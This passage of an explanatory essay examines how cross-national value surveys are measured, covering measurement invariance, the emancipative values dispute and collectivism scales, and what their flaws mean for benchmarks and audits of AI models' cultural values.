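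Uneven sampling can produce a gap between countries even if everybody answers honestly. In a 2012 online survey of students, women made up 23% of the sample in Bangladesh and 88% in Poland. If 40% of men and 60% of women in both countries approved of some action, the Bangladeshi sample would show 45% approval and the Polish sample 58%, a gap of 13 percentage points caused entirely by the different shares of women in the samples.

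The choice of questions can also be biased, and this is harder to notice. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists use around the world, rests on a key study in which 80% of participants lived in the United States and all of them spoke English. If a moral concern matters a great deal in Lagos but little in the United States, American authors may never think to ask about it, and the survey then won't measure any disagreement over it.

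### Measurement invariance, step by step

Measurement invariance is the property that a questionnaire measures the same thing on the same scale in every group. The usual test relies on factor analysis, which assumes that the answers to several related questions share a cause that nobody can observe directly. For questions about divorce, abortion and euthanasia, this underlying trait might be permissiveness about private life. The model for person i in country c answering question j is

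x_ijc = τ_jc + λ_jc · η_ic + ε_ijc,

or in words, answer = intercept + loading × trait + error. The intercept τ is the expected answer from someone whose trait score is zero. The loading λ is the amount by which the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The error ε covers everything else, such as a misread question.

Researchers then add restrictions in three steps.

1. Configural invariance requires the same questions to go with the same trait in every country. If acceptance of divorce reflects permissiveness in one country and has nothing to do with it in another, the two national scores measure different things.
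2. Metric invariance also requires each question to have the same loading everywhere. Researchers can then compare relationships across countries, such as whether permissiveness rises with education.
3. Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts. People with the same trait score then give the same answer on average wherever they live, so researchers can compare national averages.

At each step, researchers check how much worse the restricted model fits the data. One common measure is the comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit. A widely used rule treats a fall of more than 0.01 as a sign that the restriction doesn't hold across countries if two other fit measures also get worse, though some methodologists allow 0.02 for loadings when there are many countries. Intercepts fail this test more often than loadings do, according to *How to Obtain Comparable Measures for Cross-National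 Comparisons*.

Suppose every loading is 0.8 and every intercept is 1.0, except that a softer translation of the euthanasia question raises its intercept to 2.2 in country B. This unequal intercept would make people in country B score 1.2 points higher on that question, on average, than people elsewhere with the same underlying attitude.

| | Country A | Country B, if its people share A's views | Country B, if its people are stricter |
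|---|---|---|---|
| Average trait score | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Average answer on divorce | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Average answer on abortion | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Average answer on euthanasia | 5.0 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| Average of the three | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.0 |

If two countries, A and B, share the same views, a single phrase in the survey can make B appear 0.4 points more permissive. If people in B are actually stricter, the same phrase can hide the difference by making the two countries' overall averages identical.

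Unequal loadings distort the spread of answers inside a country. If the loading is 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B, two people whose trait scores differ by 5 will give answers 4 points apart in A but only 2 points apart in B, so B will seem less divided than it is.

The scalar test can miss a bias that affects every question alike, because such a bias looks just like a real difference of opinion. Suppose the euthanasia question is fine, but people in B lean towards approval on everything and add 0.4 to all three answers. The average is again 5.4, but now the intercepts can look equal, because the model attributes the whole increase to a trait average of 5.5 instead of 5.0. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, therefore warns that measurement invariance does not guarantee equivalent measurements.

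*The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2025) found that only 4% of the 929 group comparisons it examined in psychology came with a measurement invariance test. It also reports 174 new tests, of which 26% reached scalar invariance and 58% failed completely.

### Tests of two moral questionnaires

The Morally Debatable Behavior Scale sorts the World Values Survey's questions about whether actions are justifiable into three groups, each meant to measure one trait. *Can We Compare Attitudes Towards Crime Around the World?* (2024) tested the scale on the answers of 59,482 people in 44 countries from the survey's seventh wave. The scale was not invariant across all 44 countries. The researchers then tried smaller groups of countries that might understand the questions the same way. Six South-east Asian countries reached only the configural level, and the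 four English-speaking countries together reached the metric level. Scalar invariance, which researchers need before comparing averages, held only for the North American and Australasian countries.

A designer who combines these questions into a moral permissiveness score therefore has no good basis for ranking a South American country against an Asian one. This result concerns combined scores and does not show whether people in both places understand the individual question about divorce the same way.

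The Moral Foundations Questionnaire did worse. It measures five concerns that its creators believe underlie moral judgement everywhere: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. Psychologists gave a 20-item version to students in 27 countries, with 139 to 411 people in each. They divided the countries into three sets of nine so they could revise the five-part model on one set and test the revision on the next.

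In every country of the first set, the five-trait model produced at least one estimated correlation between two traits above 1, which is impossible and suggests that the model has more traits than the answers can support. When the psychologists stopped fixing the groups in advance, only 10 of the 20 items grouped mainly with the concern they were written to measure. The repaired model ran in six of the nine countries in the second set, with a comparative fit index of 0.87. This fell to 0.82 with loadings held equal across countries and 0.62 with intercepts held equal, far below the usual standard of 0.95. In the third set, the repaired model ran in only two of the nine countries.

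Small samples, the short version and a fixed question order may all have contributed. But two other questionnaires performed better on data from the same survey, so the samples are unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of such instruments, rates the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as satisfactory within Japan, New Zealand, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, but advises against comparing its average scores across cultures.

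The MFQ-2, a 2023 revision of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, splits fairness into equality (everyone should receive the same) and proportionality (people should receive what they have earned). With a single fairness score, someone who wants equal pay for a whole team and someone who wants pay to follow output could both score high while giving opposite verdicts on a contested scenario. The MFQ-2 has 36 items, uses one answer format instead of two, and was developed with data from 25 populations. This broader development makes an American bias less likely, but researchers still have to test whether average scores are comparable across the countries they study.

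Some instruments do better, including the 21-item version of Schwartz's values questionnaire, though its early results were mixed. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that researchers could separate only seven of the ten values and found metric but not scalar invariance for them. The review reports better results when the values are grouped into four broad types, with partial scalar invariance (enough of the intercepts match) for every type except openness to change.

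### The dispute over emancipative values

The most heated argument about invariance concerns the index of emancipative values, a successor to the self-expression axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map. Christian Welzel built it from twelve World Values Survey items in four groups of three. The "autonomy" items cover the qualities respondents want in children, such as independence. The "choice" items cover how acceptable they find divorce, abortion and homosexuality. The "equality" items cover women's access to education, jobs and political leadership, and the "voice" items cover free speech and having a say in decisions.

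In *The Index of Emancipative Values*, Sokolov (2018) tested the index across ten cultural zones. In every zone, at least one item had a loading that was negative, below 0.3 or statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the index failed even the configural test. Sokolov found only the "choice" items comparable across all the countries in the survey, using an approximate Bayesian method that allows loadings and intercepts to differ slightly between countries. This is encouraging for benchmark designers, because the "choice" items are direct moral verdicts, while the other nine are mostly priorities or social attitudes.

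Welzel and Inglehart had already rejected this kind of test in 2016. Factor analysis treats answers as symptoms of a trait, as a fever and a cough may both be symptoms of flu, so the answers should occur together. Welzel and Inglehart regard their index as formative, meaning that the items jointly define the concept. A consumer price index works this way, and it measures living costs well even if rent and bread prices move separately. They also argued that the index describes whole societies, so weak correlations between the items among individuals do not count against it. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), a reply to another critic, Welzel complained that scholars dismiss a measure for lacking internal coherence even when it is strongly linked to the outside conditions it should be related to.

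Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues argued in *Non-invariance?* (2021), and again in *Against the Mainstream* (2023), that because survey scales have fixed ends, answers have little room to vary together when a country's average is close to one end. For example, suppose half the people in one country accept divorce and the same half accept abortion, so the correlation between the two answers is 1. In a second country, 20% accept divorce and 2% accept abortion, and everyone who accepts abortion also accepts divorce. The correlation there is only 0.29, which is as high as those percentages allow, but a standard test could indicate that the items are related differently in the two countries.

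Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, replied that factor models for ordered categories already deal with this problem. These models treat each answer as a sign that an underlying attitude has crossed a threshold, and they estimate the correlation between the attitudes. In the example, that correlation would be close to 1 in both countries. Sokolov had used such a model because nine of the twelve items have ordered categories, so the arithmetic argument is weaker against his result than against tests that treat the answers as continuous.

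Meuleman and colleagues also objected that their opponents had given too little theoretical reason to call the index formative. They did not accept that links to outside measures could replace invariance tests, since those links mean little unless the national scores are already comparable. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) supported this last point in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, using earlier research on intelligence and response styles, two simulations, and data on the "choice" items. A bias can even strengthen the expected links. For example, if people in poorer countries are more likely to conceal their acceptance of homosexuality, recorded acceptance will track national wealth more closely than real acceptance does, and the index will look more valid than it is.

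Welzel and colleagues are right that a failed test does not prove that people understood the questions differently, and Fischer and colleagues agree that factor analysis can mislead when the data violate its assumptions. But strong correlations with wealth or democracy cannot rule out bias. Passing the approximate test does not fully clear the "choice" items of bias either, because the test could miss a tendency to conceal all three views.

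*The mismeasure of culture* (Kusano et al., 2025) points out that invariance testing grew out of concerns about fairness in high-stakes selection of individuals, and argues that researchers often misapply it when comparing cultures. A commentary, *The mismeasure of comparability*, agrees that invariance should not be a precondition for such comparisons but doubts that correlations with outside indices are the right alternative.

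The defence of the index is of limited help for a benchmark. A political scientist may only need scores that predict which countries are democracies, and an index can do that even if it misstates every country's average by half a point. But a benchmark compares a model's answers with the human answers, so the half-point error also affects the model's score.

### The collectivism error

All of these tests depend on researchers having asked about the right thing. Research on collectivism, the tendency to put group obligations before personal wishes, shows that a mistake about what to ask can last a long time.

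The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede used surveys of IBM employees to develop his dimensions of national culture, one of which contrasts individualism with collectivism. He argued that because he was comparing people with similar training in the same company, any remaining differences between countries must reflect culture. As *Clusters of cultures* explains, critics reply that comparing averages still requires scalar invariance. Matching employees in this way deals with some sampling problems, but two IBM engineers with the same job may still read a question differently. IBM staff may also have been less typical of their compatriots in poor countries than in rich ones.

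In the 1990s, psychologists developed questionnaires that asked individuals directly about collectivism, but the results were odd. Talhelm and colleagues describe a review of 76 studies that found no reliable difference between East Asia and the West. Dolan (2026) reports in *Massive study upends our understanding of the psychology of collectivism* that one meta-analysis even concluded that Japan was less collectivistic than the United States. Researchers blamed these results on response styles and people's habit of judging themselves against their neighbours. Talhelm and colleagues accept that there is evidence for both explanations, but think the main fault was in the concept of collectivism.

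The older questionnaires combined statements about general warmth towards people with statements about duties in close relationships. A typical statement about warmth was that pleasure is spending time with others, which a sociable American can endorse. A statement about duty would be that families should care for ageing parents at home. Talhelm and colleagues wrote a new scale of such duties, called "responsibilism", and gave it to 12,247 people in 100 countries. Africa and South Asia scored highest, followed by the rest of Asia, while North America, Europe and Australia scored lowest, according to ResponseSource's *New study challenges traditional cultural ideas about collectivism*. The scale overlapped little with eight of the most-cited older ones and was better at predicting outcomes such as how many people live alone and whether people expect friends to lie for them in court.

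If researchers judge a scale by whether it finds the East–West gap they expected, they cannot also treat that gap as a discovery. The behavioural evidence is more persuasive because household records do not depend on how people use a rating scale. But it still relies on links to outside measures, which Fischer and colleagues showed can coexist with bias. It supports the distinction between duty and warmth more strongly than it supports any country's exact score.

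The confusion also affects indices that researchers build from the World Values Survey. *Evidence from 43 countries that disease leaves cultures unchanged in the short-term* uses one based on the qualities people want in children:

collectivism = religious faith + obedience − feeling of responsibility,

where each quality counts 1 if the respondent chose it and 0 otherwise. A parent who wants a child to feel responsible for ageing relatives therefore loses a point for collectivism, although Talhelm and colleagues would put that duty at its centre. "Responsibility" on the survey's list might instead mean standing on one's own feet, and the word alone does not settle which meaning respondents had in mind.

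### What each failure does to a benchmark

In the earlier example, a model that describes country B's real views perfectly gives an average of 5.0. If the survey average is 5.4, the benchmark records an error of 0.4. A second model that has learned the published survey results and repeats 5.4 gets a perfect score and ranks first.

| Failure in the survey | Effect on a benchmark that uses the averages |
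|---|---|
| Questions go with different traits in different countries | A close match with a combined score does not show which attitude the model has reproduced |
| Loadings differ | Some countries look too united or too divided, so a model with the right spread of answers loses marks |
| Some intercepts differ | False gaps appear or real ones vanish, and a model gains by copying the error |
| People conceal views or lean towards approval on every question | The averages are wrong, and the scalar test may give no warning |
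| Samples differ in sex, age or education | The benchmark compares a model's answer for a whole country with the views of part of it |
| The concept is wrong | A model gains marks for treating countries as alike on something the survey never measured |

### Remedies

Alignment is a statistical method for scales that fail the scalar test. It assumes only that a scale has the same structure in every country, then estimates national averages and spreads that keep most loadings and intercepts nearly the same and let a few differ widely. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* applied it to three questions about democracy, answered by people in 60 countries. Depending on the question, between 37% and 55% of countries had unusual intercepts, well above the 20% to 29% of differing parameters that methodologists tend to tolerate. In simulations, however, the method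 recovered the national averages almost perfectly, with correlations above 0.98.

Those simulations treated the fitted model as the truth, so they show that alignment works if the model is right. The method cannot detect a bias that affects every question alike. It also produces a corrected average for an underlying trait, which is little use to a designer who needs the share of people who would approve of one particular act. Its best use in a benchmark is probably to identify questions that work differently in certain countries.

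Anchoring vignettes address differences in how people use a scale. Respondents rate themselves and also a fictional person whom the questionnaire describes in the same words everywhere. Suppose people in each of two countries rate their own obedience to their parents at an average of 3 out of 5. They also rate a man who asks his parents' advice on every large purchase but chose his own wife. If he averages 4 in the first country and 2 in the second, people in the first see themselves as less obedient than he is and people in the second see themselves as more obedient, a real difference that the self-ratings alone don't show.

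This correction only works if everyone sees the fictional person in the same way and applies the same standard to him as to themselves. That is plausible for descriptions of someone's health, but much less so for moral verdicts. People may rate the man differently because they disagree about what a son owes his parents, and correcting for that would remove the disagreement the benchmark is meant to measure. Vignettes therefore suit questions about how religious or obedient a person is better than questions about whether an act is wrong.

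Locally written questions, such as scales of filial piety (the duty to respect and care for one's parents), can reveal concerns that an exported questionnaire misses. Researchers have rarely used these scales outside Chinese-speaking countries, but the review of personality instruments reports partial scalar invariance for one of them across Italy, Malaysia and the United States. Researchers in each country can go further and write their own items for a shared concept. This improves the local fit, but people in different countries then answer different questions, so their answers can't serve as a common reference for one scenario.

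Benchmark designers can avoid many of these difficulties by using single questions instead of scales. If the anchor item for a scenario about abortion is a survey question about abortion, it does not matter whether attitudes to abortion and divorce are related in the same way everywhere. Respondents only have to understand that one question in the same way. But designers cannot check this with factor analysis, which requires several questions to distinguish an odd intercept from a real difference in attitudes.

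The designer then needs other checks, such as asking bilingual people both versions of the question, or asking some respondents what they had in mind when they answered. The designer can also consider the size of the gap. The mix of men and women alone could explain the 13-point difference between the Bangladeshi and Polish samples. The 91-point gap between Sweden and Nigeria on homosexuality is far too large for that. Concealment may exaggerate this gap, but wording and response style are very unlikely to explain all of it.

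## Turning survey questions into test scenarios

A survey question that divides people gives a model very little to judge. For example, the World Values Survey includes "abortion" in a list of actions without describing the woman, the doctor or the reason. A model asked such a question directly may refuse to answer or pick a point near the middle of the scale. When Dang and colleagues asked three small open models these questions directly, 40% of one model's answers were a 5 or a 6 out of 10. A concrete situation with two options makes a verdict harder to avoid.

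A newly written scenario has no human answers to compare with a model's, whereas people in dozens of countries have answered the survey question. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) accepted this disadvantage in *GYROval*, a benchmark of 224 newly written scenarios, because models may have memorised published questionnaires. They also report evidence against their choice from Nguyen and Ahmad, who found that returning to the original survey wording cut the noise-to-signal ratio of their least stable item from 1.45 to 0.95. A designer who gives up the survey's wording therefore has to show that the scenario still divides people along the same lines.

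### Writing the conflict

The wave 7 questionnaire of the World Values Survey includes the statement that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. Respondents choose one of five answers, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". Suppose this item has passed a selection test for divisive questions like the one described earlier. A designer might turn it into this invented scenario:

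Leila is a nurse and an only child. A hospital abroad has offered her a permanent post. Her father can no longer cook or wash without help. If she goes, her salary will pay for a carer he likes. If she stays, she will look after him herself, as he would prefer. Should she take the post?

Small changes would stop this scenario from dividing people. Without the carer, leaving would mean abandoning a helpless man, which few people would defend. If the father had a healthy wife at home, Leila would have much less reason to stay. The details also bring in other issues. Someone who firmly believes in the duty may think that paying for a carer fulfils it, and someone who rejects the duty may still want Leila to stay because they dislike emigration. Writing several scenarios with different details for each survey item keeps any one detail from deciding the result.

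Dang and colleagues automated most of the writing. They started from the ten measures behind the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map and chose three settings (family, workplace and law), on the theory that people express their values differently among relatives and among strangers. They instructed Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write two scenarios for each of the 30 combinations of measure and setting, each requiring a character to choose between the two ends of the measure. They then checked the results by hand, removed near-duplicates and scenarios that didn't force the intended choice, and kept 600. They used half to develop a method of steering models and half for testing.

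Didenko and colleagues also varied the model's role. It may advise someone, act as an agent, choose on a person's behalf or judge what somebody else has done. Combining seven themes, four roles and eight values gives the 224 scenarios. Roles matter because a person can think that Leila ought to stay and still refuse to condemn her for leaving. Scores varied by more than 20% of the scale across roles, themes, languages and sampling settings, so a single score from a single role is hard to interpret, although the ranking of the 20 models stayed broadly the same.

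The next step is to balance the wording. "Should Leila follow her dream or sacrifice herself for her father?" describes the same choice but favours one answer. The two options should be about equally long, each should come with a reason, and their order should vary. GYROval's scenarios were not fully balanced. Didenko and colleagues could automatically classify 141 of the released scenarios, and in 129 of them the secular or emancipative option, the one that counts towards the score, came second. The main test kept this order fixed. Second options were also slightly longer and contained more hedging words.

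Suppose a model has no views but picks the second option 60% of the time. It would score about 0.58 on those 141 scenarios, and a model that picks the first option 60% of the time would score about 0.42. The two models would appear to have different values when they differ only in which position they favor. A pilot had found no substantial order effect, but the team kept no record of its size or which models it covered. Dang and colleagues avoided the problem by randomly assigning the two values to options A and B.

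### Reviewing the scenarios

A woman from India, a man from Vietnam and the model Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed the 300 test scenarios that Dang and colleagues had set aside. A scenario passed if it matched its survey topic, favoured neither option and described something that could happen in daily life. By majority vote, 296 scenarios passed, 239 of them unanimously.

The pass rate is less reassuring than it looks. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two reviewers, is

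κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The two human reviewers agreed on 87.3% of scenarios, but since both passed nearly everything, they would have agreed on about 88% by chance. Kappa was therefore −0.06. Dang and colleagues call this a known paradox of kappa when almost every item passes, and prefer to rely on the majority vote.

The paradox is real, but it doesn't make the vote reliable. The published agreement rates imply that the three reviewers rejected 25, 13 and 27 scenarios, and that two of them rejected the same scenario in only four cases. If they had rejected the same numbers at random, we would expect four or five such cases. The reviewers found most scenarios acceptable, but there is no sign that they could recognise the same bad ones. All four of these scenarios concerned the traditional–secular axis, where the reviewers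 mostly disagreed about whether scenarios on religion were neutral.

GYROval's review is harder to assess. Three experts approved 91 scenarios, which then served as examples for generating the rest, and the new ones went through the same screening. Didenko and colleagues did not publish the experts' criteria or rate of agreement, and no human respondents answered the scenarios.

Reviewers can catch an absurd or slanted scenario, but they can't confirm that it divides the public the same way the survey question does, because that depends on how other people answer.

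### Do survey answers predict the choices?

Dang and colleagues recruited 65 people in Vietnam to test whether the scenarios measure the same values as the survey questions. Each person answered the ten original questions and 30 scenarios, three for each question. If the scenarios work, someone who says God is very important should choose the more religious option more often than someone who says God is unimportant.

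The researchers tested this in two ways. They used a regression to predict each individual choice from the person's survey answer, while allowing for some scenarios being more lopsided than others. They also calculated the rank correlation between a person's survey answer and the number of matching scenarios, from 0 to 3, in which that person chose the corresponding option. They corrected both analyses for running ten tests at once and counted a measure as successful if it passed at least one of the two, which six of the ten measures did.

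| Survey measure | Rank correlation | Passed which test |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of God | 0.65 | Correlation |
| Respect for authority | 0.58 | Correlation |
| Homosexuality | 0.57 | Both |
| Independence or obedience in children | 0.41 | Correlation |
| Abortion | 0.07 | Regression |
| Trust in people | −0.30 | Correlation, but with a negative sign |
| Happiness | 0.20 | Neither |
| Signing petitions | 0.13 | Neither |
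| National pride | 0.12 | Neither |
| Security or self-expression | −0.11 | Neither |

Trust shouldn't count as a success because the negative correlation, taken at face value, means that people who said most others can be trusted chose the trusting option less often. That leaves five measures with evidence in the expected direction. The results of the two tests also differ a good deal. The importance of God, for example, had the strongest correlation but no detectable effect in the regression. Each scenario had only six or seven answers on average, so the regression may have had too little data.

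Dang and colleagues explain three of the four outright failures. The survey question on happiness measures how happy respondents are, but the scenarios make a character choose between happiness and duty, and an unhappy person may favour either. The national pride scenarios set nationalism against cosmopolitanism, though someone can be proud of Vietnam and glad to have foreign colleagues. The survey question on security and self-expression is about the country's goals, while the scenarios are about a person's own life, so a voter who wants the government to fight inflation may still leave a safe job to become a musician.

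They give no reason for the petition result. The sample may have been too small. With 65 people, a true correlation of 0.25 would reach the usual level of significance only about half the time, and less often after the correction. So the scenarios may still be related to the survey answers despite the four failures, but a benchmark can't yet use those answers as a reference for the scenarios.

This matters most for the map's survival–self-expression axis, where only one of the five measures, homosexuality, has some support. Happiness, petitions and security failed the check, and the result for trust was the opposite of what was expected. A model's position on this axis therefore depends mainly on scenarios that may measure something else. On the traditional–secular axis, four of the five measures have some support. The check covered only one country, but the benchmark also compares models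 with people in Denmark, India and Mexico.

The only measures that passed the regression were the map's two moral verdicts, on homosexuality and abortion. This result supports choosing verdicts over reports of feelings or priorities as anchor items, although two measures are few to generalise from.

### An audit of advice in ten countries

The link between scenario and survey question matters even more when a researcher subtracts the score on one from the score on the other. Jeripity Venkata (2026) did this in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* to test whether models give Western advice to people everywhere. The audit used ten dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?" In one, a family has begun planning a marriage although the narrator feels no connection with the proposed partner. In others, a husband expects his wife to give up her career, an eldest child has a job offer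 abroad while the parents need support, and an employee thinks a manager has made a harmful decision.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered dilemmas posed as if by users from ten countries. The American version was in English and named no country. For each of the other nine countries, the models received the dilemmas in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. For Nigeria, all three versions were in English. This produced 840 replies, 30 of them to the American version.

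Two LLM judges, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated every reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata averaged their ratings. Each dilemma also had an anchor item from the World Values Survey. The country's average answer to that item, rescaled to run from 1 to 5, was then subtracted from the rating:

gap = average judge rating − rescaled national average.

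A positive gap is supposed to mean that the advice is more individualist than the country's people are.

The mean gap was +0.76, with +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. By topic, it was largest for the wife's career (+1.85) and the arranged marriage (about +1.8). It was slightly negative (−0.26) for challenging a manager, where the models tended to recommend caution. Japan was the only country with a negative gap (−0.43). Jeripity Venkata concluded that the models treat Japanese users according to an outdated stereotype of Japan as a group-minded society.

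Telling the models the user's country made their advice more collectivist. In the local languages, the average rating fell from 3.94 without the country sentence to 3.74 with it. Changing the language while keeping that sentence had smaller effects. Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's was 0.09 points more individualist, but the difference was not statistically significant.

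The 840 replies came from only ten dilemmas, so they are not independent. Jeripity Venkata argues that ignoring this makes the main test stricter, but ignoring it makes a false positive more likely. The gap was still clearly positive in a second analysis that accounts for the clustering. The clustering is a smaller problem than the question of what the gap measures.

### What the gap measures

The audit anchors both marriage dilemmas to a World Values Survey question it labels "Q45 Divorce". But attitudes to divorce are a poor guide to attitudes to arranged marriage. A woman may think unhappy couples should be free to separate and also think parents are the best people to choose a husband. The question number is also wrong, since divorce is question 185 in the survey questionnaire and question 45 is about whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. Only one of the audit's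 five labels has the correct question number.

| Dilemmas | Number given | Audit's label | Subject of that question in wave 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career against parents' wishes, challenging a manager, questioning a doctor | Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government |
| Wife's career | Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |
| Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage | Q45 | Divorce | Greater respect for authority |
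| Eldest child abroad, reporting a relative | Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives |
| Seeing a therapist, religious event or career | Q6 | Religion | Importance of religion |

The audit probably compared advice about marriage with attitudes to authority, although the question numbers could be misprints and the underlying data correct. Its marriage anchors give Japan 5.00, the most individualist score possible, and place India slightly above Germany and the United States, which would be a surprising ranking for acceptance of divorce. Japan's score is consistent with IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023) catalogue entry, in which 80.6% of Japanese respondents called greater respect for authority a bad thing and 1.8% called it a good thing. If the other question numbers are right too, the audit's largest gap by topic compares advice on a wife's career with confidence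 in universities.

The rescaling is also doubtful. Jeripity Venkata describes 1 and 5 as the lowest and highest possible answers, so a national average of exactly 5.00 would require every respondent to give the same extreme answer. Japan's answers on authority average 2.79 on a three-point scale, which converts to 4.59, not the published 5.00. The published figure makes more sense if the scale runs from the lowest national average to the highest. If averages on a ten-point question ranged only from 4 to 6, for example, the country at 4 would get a 1 and the country at 6 would get a 5. The anchor would then show where a country stands relative to other countries, which the judges' rating of a piece of advice does not show.

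The published averages make it possible to separate the advice from the anchors. Gaps in this table come from the unrounded figures.

| Country | Average rating of the advice | Average anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.9 | 2.1 | +1.9 |
| Russia | 4.0 | 2.8 | +1.2 |
| China | 3.7 | 2.5 | +1.2 |
| Brazil | 4.1 | 3.2 | +0.9 |
| India | 3.0 | 2.2 | +0.8 |
| Germany | 4.2 | 3.5 | +0.7 |
| United States | 4.2 | 3.6 | +0.6 |
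| South Korea | 3.9 | 3.3 | +0.5 |
| Mexico | 3.7 | 3.5 | +0.2 |
| Japan | 3.7 | 4.1 | −0.4 |

Jeripity Venkata says Nigeria and India have the largest gaps, but Russia and China have larger gaps than India. Apart from India, the advice ratings range from 3.7 to 4.2, while the anchors range from 2.1 to 4.1. Most of the variation in the gaps therefore comes from the anchors.

Japan is the clearest case. Advice to Japanese users had almost the same rating as advice to Mexican and Chinese users. If a model gave everyone advice rated 3.8, the overall average, the gap for Japan would still be about −0.3. Four of Japan's ten anchors are 5.00, the maximum rating, so the gap on those dilemmas could only be zero or negative. Jeripity Venkata found that the reversal grew slightly, to −0.48, without the three dilemmas on marriage and a wife's career. The marriage anchors therefore can't be the only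 cause, but two of the remaining seven anchors are also 5.00. The sentence "I am from Japan" did lower the rating in Japanese from 3.90 to 3.63, which may reflect a stereotype in the models, but the adjustment for Mexico was larger.

The American result is just as much a problem for the audit's conclusion. If the models simply had Western values, their advice to Americans should have a gap near zero, but the gap was +0.6. Part of that gap may come from the dilemmas themselves. The narrator with severe anxiety feels a need for help, and a doctor has recommended seeing a therapist, but the family says such problems aren't real. Advice to see the therapist is ordinary medical sense, but it can count as individualism. Several other narrators have already said what they want, so any adviser who respects their wishes will look individualist.

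The judges also add some uncertainty, since their ratings correlated at only 0.575. Their instructions named the user's country, so a judge who expects Nigerians to be collectivist might rate the same advice as more individualist for a Nigerian than for a German.

The audit still shows that the judges placed the models' advice at or above the midpoint for every country, and that the advice varied less between countries than one might expect. That may well be a problem for users in Nigeria or India, but the audit doesn't show how large it is. GPT-4o independently chose the same anchors for seven of the ten dilemmas, but this is only weak support for them because it had to choose from the same five labels and had no reason to check the question numbers.

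The same questionnaire has much better anchors for several of the dilemmas. The statement about caring for parents fits the eldest child who wants to move abroad, and question 185 fits the unhappy marriage. A statement that being a housewife is as fulfilling as paid work comes close to the wife's dilemma. The core questionnaire has nothing similar for arranged marriage, so a researcher would have to ask people about the scenario itself.

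### Ten options instead of two

Two options may be too few when people around the world hold more than two positions on a question. *CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2025) offers ten. Its open-ended questions, such as how a family should share its responsibilities, come from CDEval, an earlier benchmark of cultural values. For each question, OpenAI's o3 model wrote one answer for each of ten groups of countries, including Nordic Europe, Southern Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa. The groups come from GLOBE, a study of organisational behaviour in 62 societies, and o3 based each answer on the group's GLOBE results. The answers don't name the culture they represent.

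Software flagged pairs of answers that shared too much wording, and o3 rewrote them. The researchers dropped 22 questions where the rewriting failed, leaving 2,182. A human annotator checked whether each answer would seem reasonable in its region. The researchers rotated the order of the options so that each region's answer appeared equally often in every position.

All 17 models that Rahman and Salam tested chose the Nordic answer most often. They chose it 20.2% of the time on average, with a range of 16.1% to 30.6%, compared with 10% for random choice. They chose the answers for Eastern Europe and for the Middle East and North Africa less than 6% of the time each. The order of the options made little difference.

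The result is consistent across models, but its meaning depends on what o3 wrote. o3 inferred the "Nordic" answer to, say, a family quarrel from a few numbers about Nordic organisations. Nobody in Sweden or Finland confirmed that they would give this answer, and a single annotator judged what is reasonable in all ten regions. Rahman and Salam also had no human choices to compare with the models' choices. If Nigerians and Egyptians prefer the Nordic answers too, perhaps because those answers sound conciliatory, the models' preference isn't evidence of a Western bias. Researchers could test this by showing people in each region the ten answers without labels.

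*D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also moves beyond two options, with 10,000 everyday dilemmas in Chinese that each have four possible actions. Models drafted the dilemmas, and human annotators revised them to make the conflicts more complex. In one, a pesticide dealer faces a ban on the products his family has sold for three generations, while farmers refuse the alternatives and rival dealers threaten a boycott. The tested model answers in its own words, and LLM judges match its reply to the four actions. But the actions carry different weights in the final score, and the annotators treated some of them as departures from "universal values", so the benchmark scores some answers as better than others even though its dilemmas were designed to be ambiguous.

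### Translating, adapting or collecting

A scenario written in English can keep its American setting when it is translated. *MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a story set at Thanksgiving or in a Wendy's restaurant, which makes little sense as a Korean or Indian dilemma. Its benchmark, MCLASH, adapts 345 long English situations for speakers of Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish. The model Qwen3-32B replaced names, companies, institutions and events with local ones, so a large American technology firm might become Naver or Kakao in the Korean version. Native speakers then corrected the results. GPT-4o, which was also tried for this job, mostly translated the text and left the setting American.

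The Malay version kept 330 of the 345 original situations, the Hindi version 277 and the Chinese version 264. Nearly a quarter of the originals have no Chinese counterpart because they were irrelevant to the culture or the model adapted them badly. A designer who had simply translated all 345 might have mistaken odd answers to the unsuitable ones for cultural differences.

This is a good argument against plain translation, but MCLASH still doesn't contain scenarios that began in each culture. Lee and colleagues told the model to preserve the human values at stake in the original, so a conflict familiar in Seoul but unknown to American authors can't enter the benchmark. They also treat each language as a single culture, so Spain and Mexico share one version.

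MCLASH pairs every situation with descriptions of characters, and the model has to decide as each character would. In one English case, an Oregon fire chief let off-duty firefighters take wood from trees they had cut down. A character who cares equally about public ethics and about forgiving honest mistakes should find it unclear whether punishing the chief is acceptable. The correct answer follows from the character description, so MCLASH needs no survey and avoids disagreement between populations. It therefore tests whether a model can reason from a stated perspective, which is close to steerable pluralism.

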